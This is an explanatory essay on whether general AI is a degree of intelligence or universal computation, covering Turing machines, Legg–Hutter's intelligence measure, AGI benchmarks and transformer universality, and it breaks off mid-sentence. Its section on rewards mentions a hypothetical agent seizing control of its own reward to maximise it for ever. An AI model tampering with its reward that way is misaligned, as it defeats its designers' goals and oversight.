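# Is general AI better understood as a degree of intelligence or as a universal computer?

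## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most or all kinds of mental work, unlike a spam filter or a chess program, which does one. Researchers disagree about what "general" means. On the degree view, general intelligence is a capacity that systems have in different amounts. People have it, and a superintelligence would have much more of it. On the universality view, a general AI is best modelled as a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, or as a universal learner, and a system is either general or not. On the specialisation view, all people and machines are specialised, and no finite system is general.

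This dispute is partly about words, but people base expectations on those words, especially about what a very capable machine would try to do. Someone who thinks of general AI as a degree of intelligence may expect a person with far more brainpower, while someone who thinks of it as a universal computer may expect a machine that runs whatever program it holds.

### The exchange of December 2025

In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (December 2025), a podcast interview, the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun attacked the idea of AGI. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, where players choose a move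 by following a branching tree of moves and replies. Machines beat people easily because human memory is too small to hold much of that tree.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, referring to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no single learning method is best for every problem. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, "approximate Turing Machines". He conceded that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, may fall short of perfect play,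 but he was impressed that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", and LeCun replied. According to the paraphrase in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun called the disagreement largely semantic and objected to treating "general" and "human-level" as the same thing. He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said that under real limits it is hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishing fraction of all possible functions. He has held the same position since. In February 2026 he told an audience in India that humans are "extremely specialised", according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via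 Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored that month, restates the dispute but is more doubtful about the concession, calling the brain's approximate Turing-completeness "far from an obvious fact".

Hassabis and LeCun both accept that a finite system must specialise, and in December both accepted that a brain with unlimited time and memory could in principle compute whatever a computer can. They disagree about which of these facts should decide whether the word "general" applies. Hassabis considers what the architecture could do with unlimited resources, while LeCun considers how much of the space of problems a real brain handles well.

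The word "universal" has two technical meanings, which makes the exchange harder to follow. Shane Legg (another co-founder of DeepMind) and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as a numerical measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. A universal Turing machine can run any program, however slowly. Hassabis was crediting brains with something close to Turing's kind of universality, not with high universal intelligence, so what he calls "general" is the property that the universality view is about.

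### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a finite list of exact instructions that can be followed without understanding their purpose. A knitting pattern is similar, since a knitter can follow it stitch by stitch and produce a sleeve without having pictured one beforehand. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* requires the instructions to be exact and finite in number, and to produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error. A person must also be able to carry them out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity.

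In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced this informal idea with a precise one. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) describes his machine as having a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The program is the table of these rules. De Mol's first example has two rules. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and goes back to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0101 and so on for ever.

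Arithmetic takes only a few more rules. Suppose a row of 1s stands for a number, with one extra 1 so that zero is visible too. Then 3 is four 1s and 4 is five 1s, with a single 0 between them on the tape. To add them, the machine erases the first 1, turns the separating 0 into a 1, and erases one more 1 from the front. Eight 1s remain, which is 7. The table contains no rule about addition, and the machine adds because of how people have agreed to read the tape.

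The most important step for AI is recognising that a table of rules is a string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that reads a description of any other machine's program and carries out that program. A phone is an everyday version because it can be a calculator, a map or a chess opponent depending on which app is running, whereas a pocket calculator does only the job its makers wired into it. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces both Turing's universal machine and the theory behind today's stored-program computers to treating programs as data.

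A phone is only a finite version of the idealised machine. Turing's definition puts no limit on tape or time. De Mol explains that with such a limit, some computable functions would be excluded merely because the machine ran out of room. But without one, a function can be computable and still far from feasible. Some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Hassabis's word "approximate" allows for this gap between computable and feasible, and LeCun's reply is about how large it is.

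A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate a universal Turing machine, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can do this, such as a clerk with a rulebook and an endless supply of pencils and paper. At each step, he looks up the current state and symbol, writes down what the rulebook gives for that pair, and moves to the next square. He could run any program, though he might need a century for something a phone does in a fraction of a second. The clerk is close to Turing's own starting point, since in 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living.

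The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. For example, a schoolchild can do long division by rote, so according to the thesis some Turing machine can do it too. Nobody has proved the thesis, and a proof in the ordinary sense is hard to give because "effective method" is an informal notion. Emil Post, a contemporary of Turing's, called it a working hypothesis and wanted people to go on checking it.

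The evidence for it is nonetheless strong. Every function examined so far that can be calculated by rote can also be computed by a Turing machine. More strikingly, logicians defined calculability in quite different ways (Church with a system of repeated substitutions, others with recursive functions or idealised registers) and all arrived at the same class of functions. That is why "anything computable" has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on the design of a particular machine.

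A universal machine can do anything that any other machine can do, but some well-defined tasks are impossible for every machine. Turing proved that no machine can work out, for every formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. A counting argument also shows that such gaps must exist. Programs can be listed one after another, but there are more real numbers than any such list can hold, so most real numbers have no program that prints their digits.

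The thesis also doesn't settle anything about minds by itself. It concerns what a person can do by rote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that recent philosophy of mind often misreads it. Hassabis made the further claim that the brain is roughly a Turing machine. His claim about learning goes further still, because a universal learner would have to find the right program from experience, whereas a universal computer runs the program it is given. The clerk with the rulebook is plainly a universal computer, but nothing about him suggests that he is a universal learner.

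### Two questions about the same system

The degree view treats intelligence as an ability that systems can have more or less of, just as someone who can swim the English Channel is a better swimmer than someone who can only swim a width of the pool. On this view, we can describe how able a system is with a score, a ranking or a comparison with people. Several well-known definitions of AGI use a comparison with people, including one that sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

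The universality view classifies a machine by what it could be made to compute, regardless of its speed or skill. A home computer from the 1980s, if continually given more memory, could compute every function that a modern data centre can. The two machines are therefore equal on this view, even though they differ enormously in ability.

So one person can give answers that seem contradictory but are consistent. In December, Hassabis described AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, general in his theoretical sense. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that today's AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The first statement is about what a kind of system could learn with enough time, memory and data, and the second is about what existing systems can do.

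LeCun's position does not quite fit either question as its proponents would put it. He asks how able people are across all possible problems, not only the ones people care about. In short, the specialisation view is that a human being scores close to zero on that measure.

### Goals, and why the concept seems to matter for them

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so serves a final goal. Suppose a woman saves money each week to buy a train ticket so that she can see her brother. Saving the money and buying the ticket are instrumental goals, and seeing her brother is a final goal if she doesn't want it for the sake of something else. Money is instrumental for her but might be a final goal for a miser. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to whatever goal is given. She can use it to work out that the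 Tuesday train is cheaper, but not to decide whether the visit is worth making.

Economists and decision theorists often describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a commuter assigns 10 to arriving at work dry and on time, 7 to arriving on time but soaked, and 2 to arriving dry but late. If he cycles in the rain, he is certain to arrive on time but soaked, which has a value of 7. The train keeps him dry and runs on time four days out of five, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and he takes the train. The numbers represent his preferences, including how much risk he will accept for a better outcome, rather than amounts of pleasure. The definition doesn't restrict what an agent can prefer, so a utility function could give higher numbers to outcomes with more red cars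 parked in Lisbon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

The choice between the two concepts seems relevant to whether to believe him. Someone who hears that a general AI is "like us, but more so" will tend to assume that it resembles a person in other ways too. The only highly intelligent beings anyone has met get hungry, want company and care what others think of them, and most have some sort of conscience, so the listener imagines a more intelligent being with the same wants, perhaps improved. "Runs any program" suggests a different picture, because a laptop will run a chess program that plays to lose just as well as one that plays to win. If a utility function is a rule a computer can follow, then it seems to be one more program, and a machine that can run any program would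 appear to have no built-in limit on its aims.

Both suggestions offer a picture but not yet an argument, and the people in the dispute don't hold the combinations of views that these pictures would lead us to expect. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, but he also insists that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things", which separates ability from aims much as Bostrom does. Bostrom's thesis seems to belong with the universal computer, but he states it in terms of a "level" of intelligence, which is the vocabulary of degrees.

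## Intelligence as a capacity that comes in degrees

When Bostrom writes of a "level" of intelligence, he assumes that one mind can have more of it than another. Ordinary experience supports this assumption. An ant can remember the way back to food, while apes and some birds can imitate and deceive others of their kind. A ten-year-old can solve problems that a four-year-old can't, and some ten-year-olds can solve more of them than others. AI models improve from one version to the next, often at many tasks at once. On the degree view, these are all differences in how much general intelligence something has.

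A chess computer can beat every human at chess but do nothing else, so anyone who calls it more or less intelligent than a human overall has to explain how to add up its abilities. Most objections to the degree view concern how to do this, especially how much each ability should count.

### The general factor in human testing

The oldest evidence comes from psychology. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, trace modern testing to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 published a set of 30 short tasks for children, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Children's scores predicted how well they did at school. The psychologist Charles Spearman pointed out that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He called the element common to these tests *g*, for "general intelligence".

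If a school tests its pupils on vocabulary, arithmetic and picturing rotated shapes, those who do well on one test will tend to do well on the others. A single number for each pupil accounts for a good part of the differences on all three tests, and that number is an estimate of *g*. A pupil with an average *g* may still be unusually musical, so many psychologists arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities branching out below it. Raymond Cattell added a distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, what someone has already learned. A teenager may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallised intelligence.

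This is good evidence that "more intelligent" means something when we compare people. It is weaker evidence about machines, because *g* describes how abilities vary together within a population. The correlation doesn't show that one mechanism produces all the abilities, and a machine whose designers built each ability separately might not have the correlation at all. (Whether AI benchmark scores share a common factor is a separate empirical question.)

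Another problem with IQ is that modern tests score each person relative to others, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter rejected such a scale for machines because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. They wanted a score that did not depend on who else took the test.

### A score for any agent

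Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well things are going. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good learner will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter took the idea of reward partly from research on animals, in which an experimenter can't explain a task to a rat but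 can feed it when it does the right thing.

Legg and Hutter included every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe, even if chance plays a part in it. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They noted that intelligence tests already reward people for following this principle. For example, almost everyone who is asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. The answer 58 fits the evidence just as well, but we reject it because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

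A good measure of intelligence should reward sound guesses on average, over many environments, instead of judging an agent by one result, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. An intelligent player will be answering yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

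To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zero a trillion times. A long random string usually has a high K because no program much shorter than the string will print it. An environment gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

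**Score of agent = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected total reward in that environment**

Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, which keeps the sum finite.

To see how the score works, suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| | First environment (weight 1/2) | Second (weight 1/4) | Third (weight 1/8) | Score |
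|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X's reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 |
| Agent Y's reward | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

Agent X comes out slightly ahead, although Y does far better in two environments out of three, because X excels in the simplest one.

Legg and Hutter argued that the full measure ranks familiar kinds of agent sensibly. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and has a small weight. A crude program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. A program that also looks ahead would do better still. For example, an agent on a playground slide might get a small reward each turn for resting at the bottom, while climbing brings nothing now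 and a much larger reward on the next turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will hardly ever climb.

AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. Legg and Hutter were unsure where people would rank. The human brain is largely adapted to information from human senses, so they thought some learning algorithms might score as well or better.

No computer can calculate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. They offered the formula as a definition and left practical tests for later.

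Their definition is the most precise version of the degree view, and it is built entirely from ideas in the universality view. The environments are those that a universal Turing machine could simulate, and K is the length of a program for such a machine. They suggested that a broader well-defined measure would seem to contradict the Church-Turing thesis. The agent being tested doesn't have to be universal, though. Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random both have scores. So someone can treat intelligence as a matter of degree while using a universal computer to define the scale.

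### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A game of noughts and crosses takes about a page of instructions in most programming languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in command for the game. Program length also varies between universal Turing machines, so Legg and Hutter had to fix one as the reference machine to give every environment a definite K.

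The choice of universal machine doesn't matter much for measuring how complex something is. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a translating program, so changing machines can add no more to K than the length of that program, which is negligible for a long string. The choice matters more in a weighted sum, where each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, so a ten-bit translating program can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

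In the toy case, suppose that on a second machine the programs for the three environments are 3, 2 and 1 bits long, instead of 1, 2 and 3. No program's length has changed by more than two bits, but the weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Agent X scores 0.1125 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2625, and agent Y scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.65. Y now wins easily, although neither agent behaves differently.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the full measure can go wrong in the same way and much more badly. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and every agent that chooses hell scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. Making every other program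 about ten bits longer is enough to shrink all the other weights to about a thousandth of their former size. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close as we like to the maximum. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped invent, "entirely subjective".

A good learner overcomes an unlucky choice of machine when its only task is to predict. A program that predicts the next digit in a sequence receives the right answer after each guess, so a poor starting assumption leads to a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that acts may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and it may fall into a trap that it can't leave.

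Agents can be ranked by intelligence only after someone has chosen how to weight the environments. Without weights, one agent would surely be more intelligent than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter showed that this never happens across all computable environments. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that brings them both to that point, then forever rewards whoever acted like the first agent and gives nothing to anyone who didn't. Another environment rewards the second agent's choice in the same way, so neither agent is better everywhere.

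Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that a change of reference machine could change the ranking. They proposed using only simple machines, and expected the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) made a practical version of the measure with a simple machine and got sensible results, which is encouraging. But they tried only one machine, so they didn't test whether the ranking would survive a change to another. Their experiment also came before Leike and Hutter's proofs.

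Leike and Hutter agreed that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by comparing how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution. Researchers could accept only machines that are easy to translate into some agreed standard, but then they would have to justify the standard. A simple machine may be good enough for comparing learning programs in practice, but in theory the ranking still depends on which machine is chosen, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify one.

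Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes defining intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and a further argument is needed to show that simple worlds should dominate a test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter offer one: an agent has to guess what world it is in, and intelligent agents favour simple guesses. But if they weighted all environments more evenly, as LeCun seems to when he says that a brain can represent only a vanishing fraction of possible functions, a brain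 would look much less impressive.

### People as the yardstick

Researchers tracking the progress of real AI systems usually compare them with people. This makes the problem of weights easier, because researchers can restrict the test to things that people do and care about.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones, which have to reach a given level across most tasks. Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are both Virtuoso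 but narrow. The leading chatbots of around 2024 were general but only Emerging.

Morris and colleagues wanted to judge systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it or whether they are conscious. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also thought a general system should be able to learn new skills. The same survey says Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale has several levels of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels of generality, based on how wide a range of tasks an agent has mastered. So this well-known scale of degrees originally treated generality as either/or, much as the universality view does, although it defined "general" by what a system can already do rather than by what it could compute in principle.

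The levels don't specify which tasks to use. Google DeepMind returned to that problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a classification of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had already attempted this in detail in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which sets the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult. They based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy of abilities that grew out of research on *g* and on fluid and crystallised intelligence.

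"A Definition of AGI" divides general intelligence into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a score of 100% means AGI. Each domain has smaller parts with example questions and, in some cases, pass marks. To test long-term memory, a tester might ask a model for the name of someone it met yesterday. To test on-the-spot reasoning, a tester might ask it to sort cards by a rule it can discover only from being told "right" or "wrong". The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

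| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the domain scores add up to 57%. Both models are old by the standards of the field, so their totals do not show what current systems can do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its numbers for AI from this table. Hendrycks and colleagues intended people to apply the test by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time, so different graders could give the same model different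 scores.

The scores for separate domains are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so someone who talked to it on Monday would have to explain everything again on Tuesday. Developers can partly hide this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as a transcript of Monday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is. Processing a long text takes a lot of computation, and the method fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience.

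The model of human-AI coevolution groups eight of the domains into Cattell's two kinds of intelligence, crystallised and fluid. GPT-5 scored 33 out of 50 on crystallised abilities and 14 out of 30 on fluid ones, while GPT-4 scored 22 and 5. The grouping is rough (it counts storing new memories as crystallised, for instance), but the scores suggest that GPT-5 was better at using what it had learned than at dealing with the unfamiliar.

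Weights are a problem for this test too. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points even if it could retain nothing new, and asks whether we could call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* likewise objects to averaging the ten domain scores, since high scores in some domains can make up for a complete failure in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would instead give GPT-5 a total of zero, because one of its ten scores is zero.

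Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point. They say equal weights are one reasonable choice among others, and that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full set of domain scores along with the total.

GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it scores higher however we weight them. Leike and Hutter proved that this kind of all-round superiority is impossible across all computable environments, but it is possible here because the test has only ten domains, all taken from human abilities. The results therefore support the degree view's claim that GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4 at what people do. The claim that it was exactly 30 points more capable depends on the weights, and the results don't show that it was more intelligent in every respect.

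Measuring AI against humans also works poorly at the top of the scale. A system gets no extra credit for being far better than a well-educated adult. Similarly, two systems that outperform everyone are both labeled "Superhuman", even if one is much better than the other. We therefore can't use the scale to measure how much more intelligent one superintelligence is than another, although the idea of a superintelligence as "more of the same" seems to need such a comparison.

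The second limit is that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter criticised earlier proposals to give machines human intelligence tests. If a person does well on puzzles about shapes and number sequences, we can assume that nobody programmed them separately for each type of puzzle, but someone may have programmed a computer that way. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by testing a wide range of abilities, and they advise testers to reword questions in case a model has seen them in training. They also treat a good score on a set of questions as necessary, but usually not sufficient, for having the ability being tested.

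### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Skill at chess is a sign of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers, in which case the skill is a sign of their intelligence rather than the program's.

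Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into new skills. Suppose one program reaches a certain standard at an unfamiliar card game after 50 games and another after 5 million. A test of skill would give them the same score, but if they began with the same knowledge, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The definition also accounts for the range of tasks a system can learn and how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, to rely only on knowledge close to what people are born with, so that neither people nor machines could gain much from extra preparation.

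Legg and Hutter would have disagreed with Chollet about some cases. Their measure rewards quick learning, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But they would still call an agent highly intelligent if it succeeded everywhere by looking up ready-made answers in a gigantic table. They wrote that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly inefficient one. On Chollet's definition, the table would show how much someone had put into the system beforehand.

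Chollet's measure also bears on the December argument. Two systems could both be general in Hassabis's sense even if one needed a thousand times more data than the other to learn the same thing. Chollet's measure captures that difference, so people can accept that a brain and a machine are both universal learners and still ask which is more intelligent.

### Abilities, rewards and goals

Even if one of these measures worked perfectly and a machine scored far above any person, it would still be hard to tell from the score what the machine would try to do.

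In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, and the agent's only goal is to collect as much of it as possible. The designer of an environment can reward winning at chess, curing a disease or painting fences green. The score measures instrumental intelligence, which is how well the agent pursues whatever is rewarded, and not which rewards an agent should want or would choose for itself. Legg and Hutter said that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but they made this system part of the environment for convenience. They didn't give the agent control over its rewards because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward for ever, rather like a person taking drugs.

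A low score is also hard to interpret. Leike and Hutter point out that getting an extremely low score is as hard as getting an extremely high one. An agent that wanted to avoid reward would have to understand its environments as well as the best reward-seeker does, yet it would get the lowest score. So the measure tracks ability only in agents that want reward. It can't be used to test whether very able agents tend to want similar things, because it scores every agent as if it wanted reward.

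Comparison with people makes a different assumption tempting. Human abilities come as a package in the people we know, and one of them is moral reasoning. If a machine matched an educated adult across the whole range of human thought, it would presumably be able to follow a moral argument and find the flaw in a bad one. It is natural to go further and expect it to care about the conclusion. (The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a generally intelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals.)

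The existing tests give little support for that further step. Hendrycks and colleagues include morality under common sense, which is worth 2 points out of 100. One of their example questions is whether people would typically get angry on learning that someone had burned children for fun. To earn the 2 points, a system has to score above 80% on questions about commonsense morality and above 85% on questions about everyday physical situations. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks. This shows that they could predict ordinary moral judgements, which a con man can also do, since he needs to know what his victims would object to in order to hide it.

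## General AI as a universal computer

People who hold the universality view ask whether a machine can run any program, so they don't have to decide which tests to use or how much each ability should count. The history of computing partly supports their view. Engineers once built separate machines for separate kinds of calculation, such as predicting tides or adding up sales. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing pointed out that a digital computer can imitate any machine that works in distinct steps, so nobody needs a new machine for each job unless speed matters. If thinking is a kind of computation, then an ordinary computer with enough memory could think, and building a general AI means finding the right program.

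"Universal" can mean three things. A system might be able to run any program it is given. It might be able to learn any computable function from experience, which is close to what Hassabis claimed for brains and foundation models. Or it might be able to explain anything that has an explanation, which is what the physicist David Deutsch claims for people. These abilities are easy to confuse, but one doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a cook who can follow any recipe may not be able to work out how to make a dish by tasting it, and a cook who can do both may not know why bread rises.

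### Where a neural network keeps its tape

To prove that a system is Turing-complete, researchers have to show that it can follow the rules of Turing's 1936 universal machine and store the machine's endless tape. For neural networks, storing the tape is the harder part. A network consists of a fixed number of simple units that pass numbers to one another, so it has no obvious place to store unlimited data.

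In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network, which feeds its own results back in at the next step, can store a Turing machine's tape in the digits of a number. In a simplified version of their method, a tape that reads 0110 becomes the number 0.0110. To put a 1 at the front, the network divides by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.10110. The number needs as many digits as the tape has squares, so the method fails on a real chip, which rounds numbers off.

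Today's language models are transformers, which read text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and produce the next one. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave the first formal proof that transformers are Turing-complete. Their proof relied on numbers that become more precise as the input gets longer.

### Why intermediate steps matter

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it takes the same number of steps on a hard question as on an easy one. It can take more steps if it first writes out some working, called a chain of thought, because it can read the tokens it has already written before producing the next.

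*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how much intermediate tokens help a transformer. One example is tracking five cups, each hiding a ball of a different colour, through a long list of moves. A person can find the final order by writing down the new arrangement after every move. Computer scientists widely believe that a transformer can't find the final order for lists of every length if it answers straight away. It can if the number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the length of the list.

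| Intermediate tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that very shallow circuits can solve |
| About log *n* (ten for a thousand tokens) | Slightly more at most |
| About *n* | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some fixed power of *n* |

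For example, a transformer can use about *n*² tokens to determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another. Some of the limits in the table depend on standard but unproved conjectures.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, each intermediate token records one step of a Turing machine: the new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape, so before each step it has to work out which symbol is under the head. Similarly, a chess player who has only a list of the moves so far can work out what is on a square by finding the last move that affected it. The transformer adds up the head's movements to find its position, then uses attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier tokens, to find the last symbol written there.

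Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that the network's precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. It also uses an idealised "hard" attention, which ignores every token except the best matches, and a small change to the way transformers rescale numbers between layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also proves that intermediate steps make transformers more powerful, even when precision does not grow. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results still place transformers that answer immediately within the same small class of problems.

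A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens it writes. So whether a language model is universal depends partly on how people use it, and the same network can be very limited when it answers immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably impractical.

### Making a language model act as a universal machine

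These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that any trained network is one of them. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. By itself, the model could read only a limited amount of text, which made it equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Schuurmans connected it to an external memory without changing its weights, the numbers set by training.

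He had it simulate one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which has 15 states, called A to O, and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. Its whole program is a table of 30 entries. In state A, for example, the machine always leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, but it enters state B if it read a 0 and stays in state A if it read a 1.

The external memory held the tape as a set of numbered entries, along with the position of the head and a prompt for each state. Suppose the machine was in state A at position 42, and the symbol there was a 1. The simulation then went through these steps:

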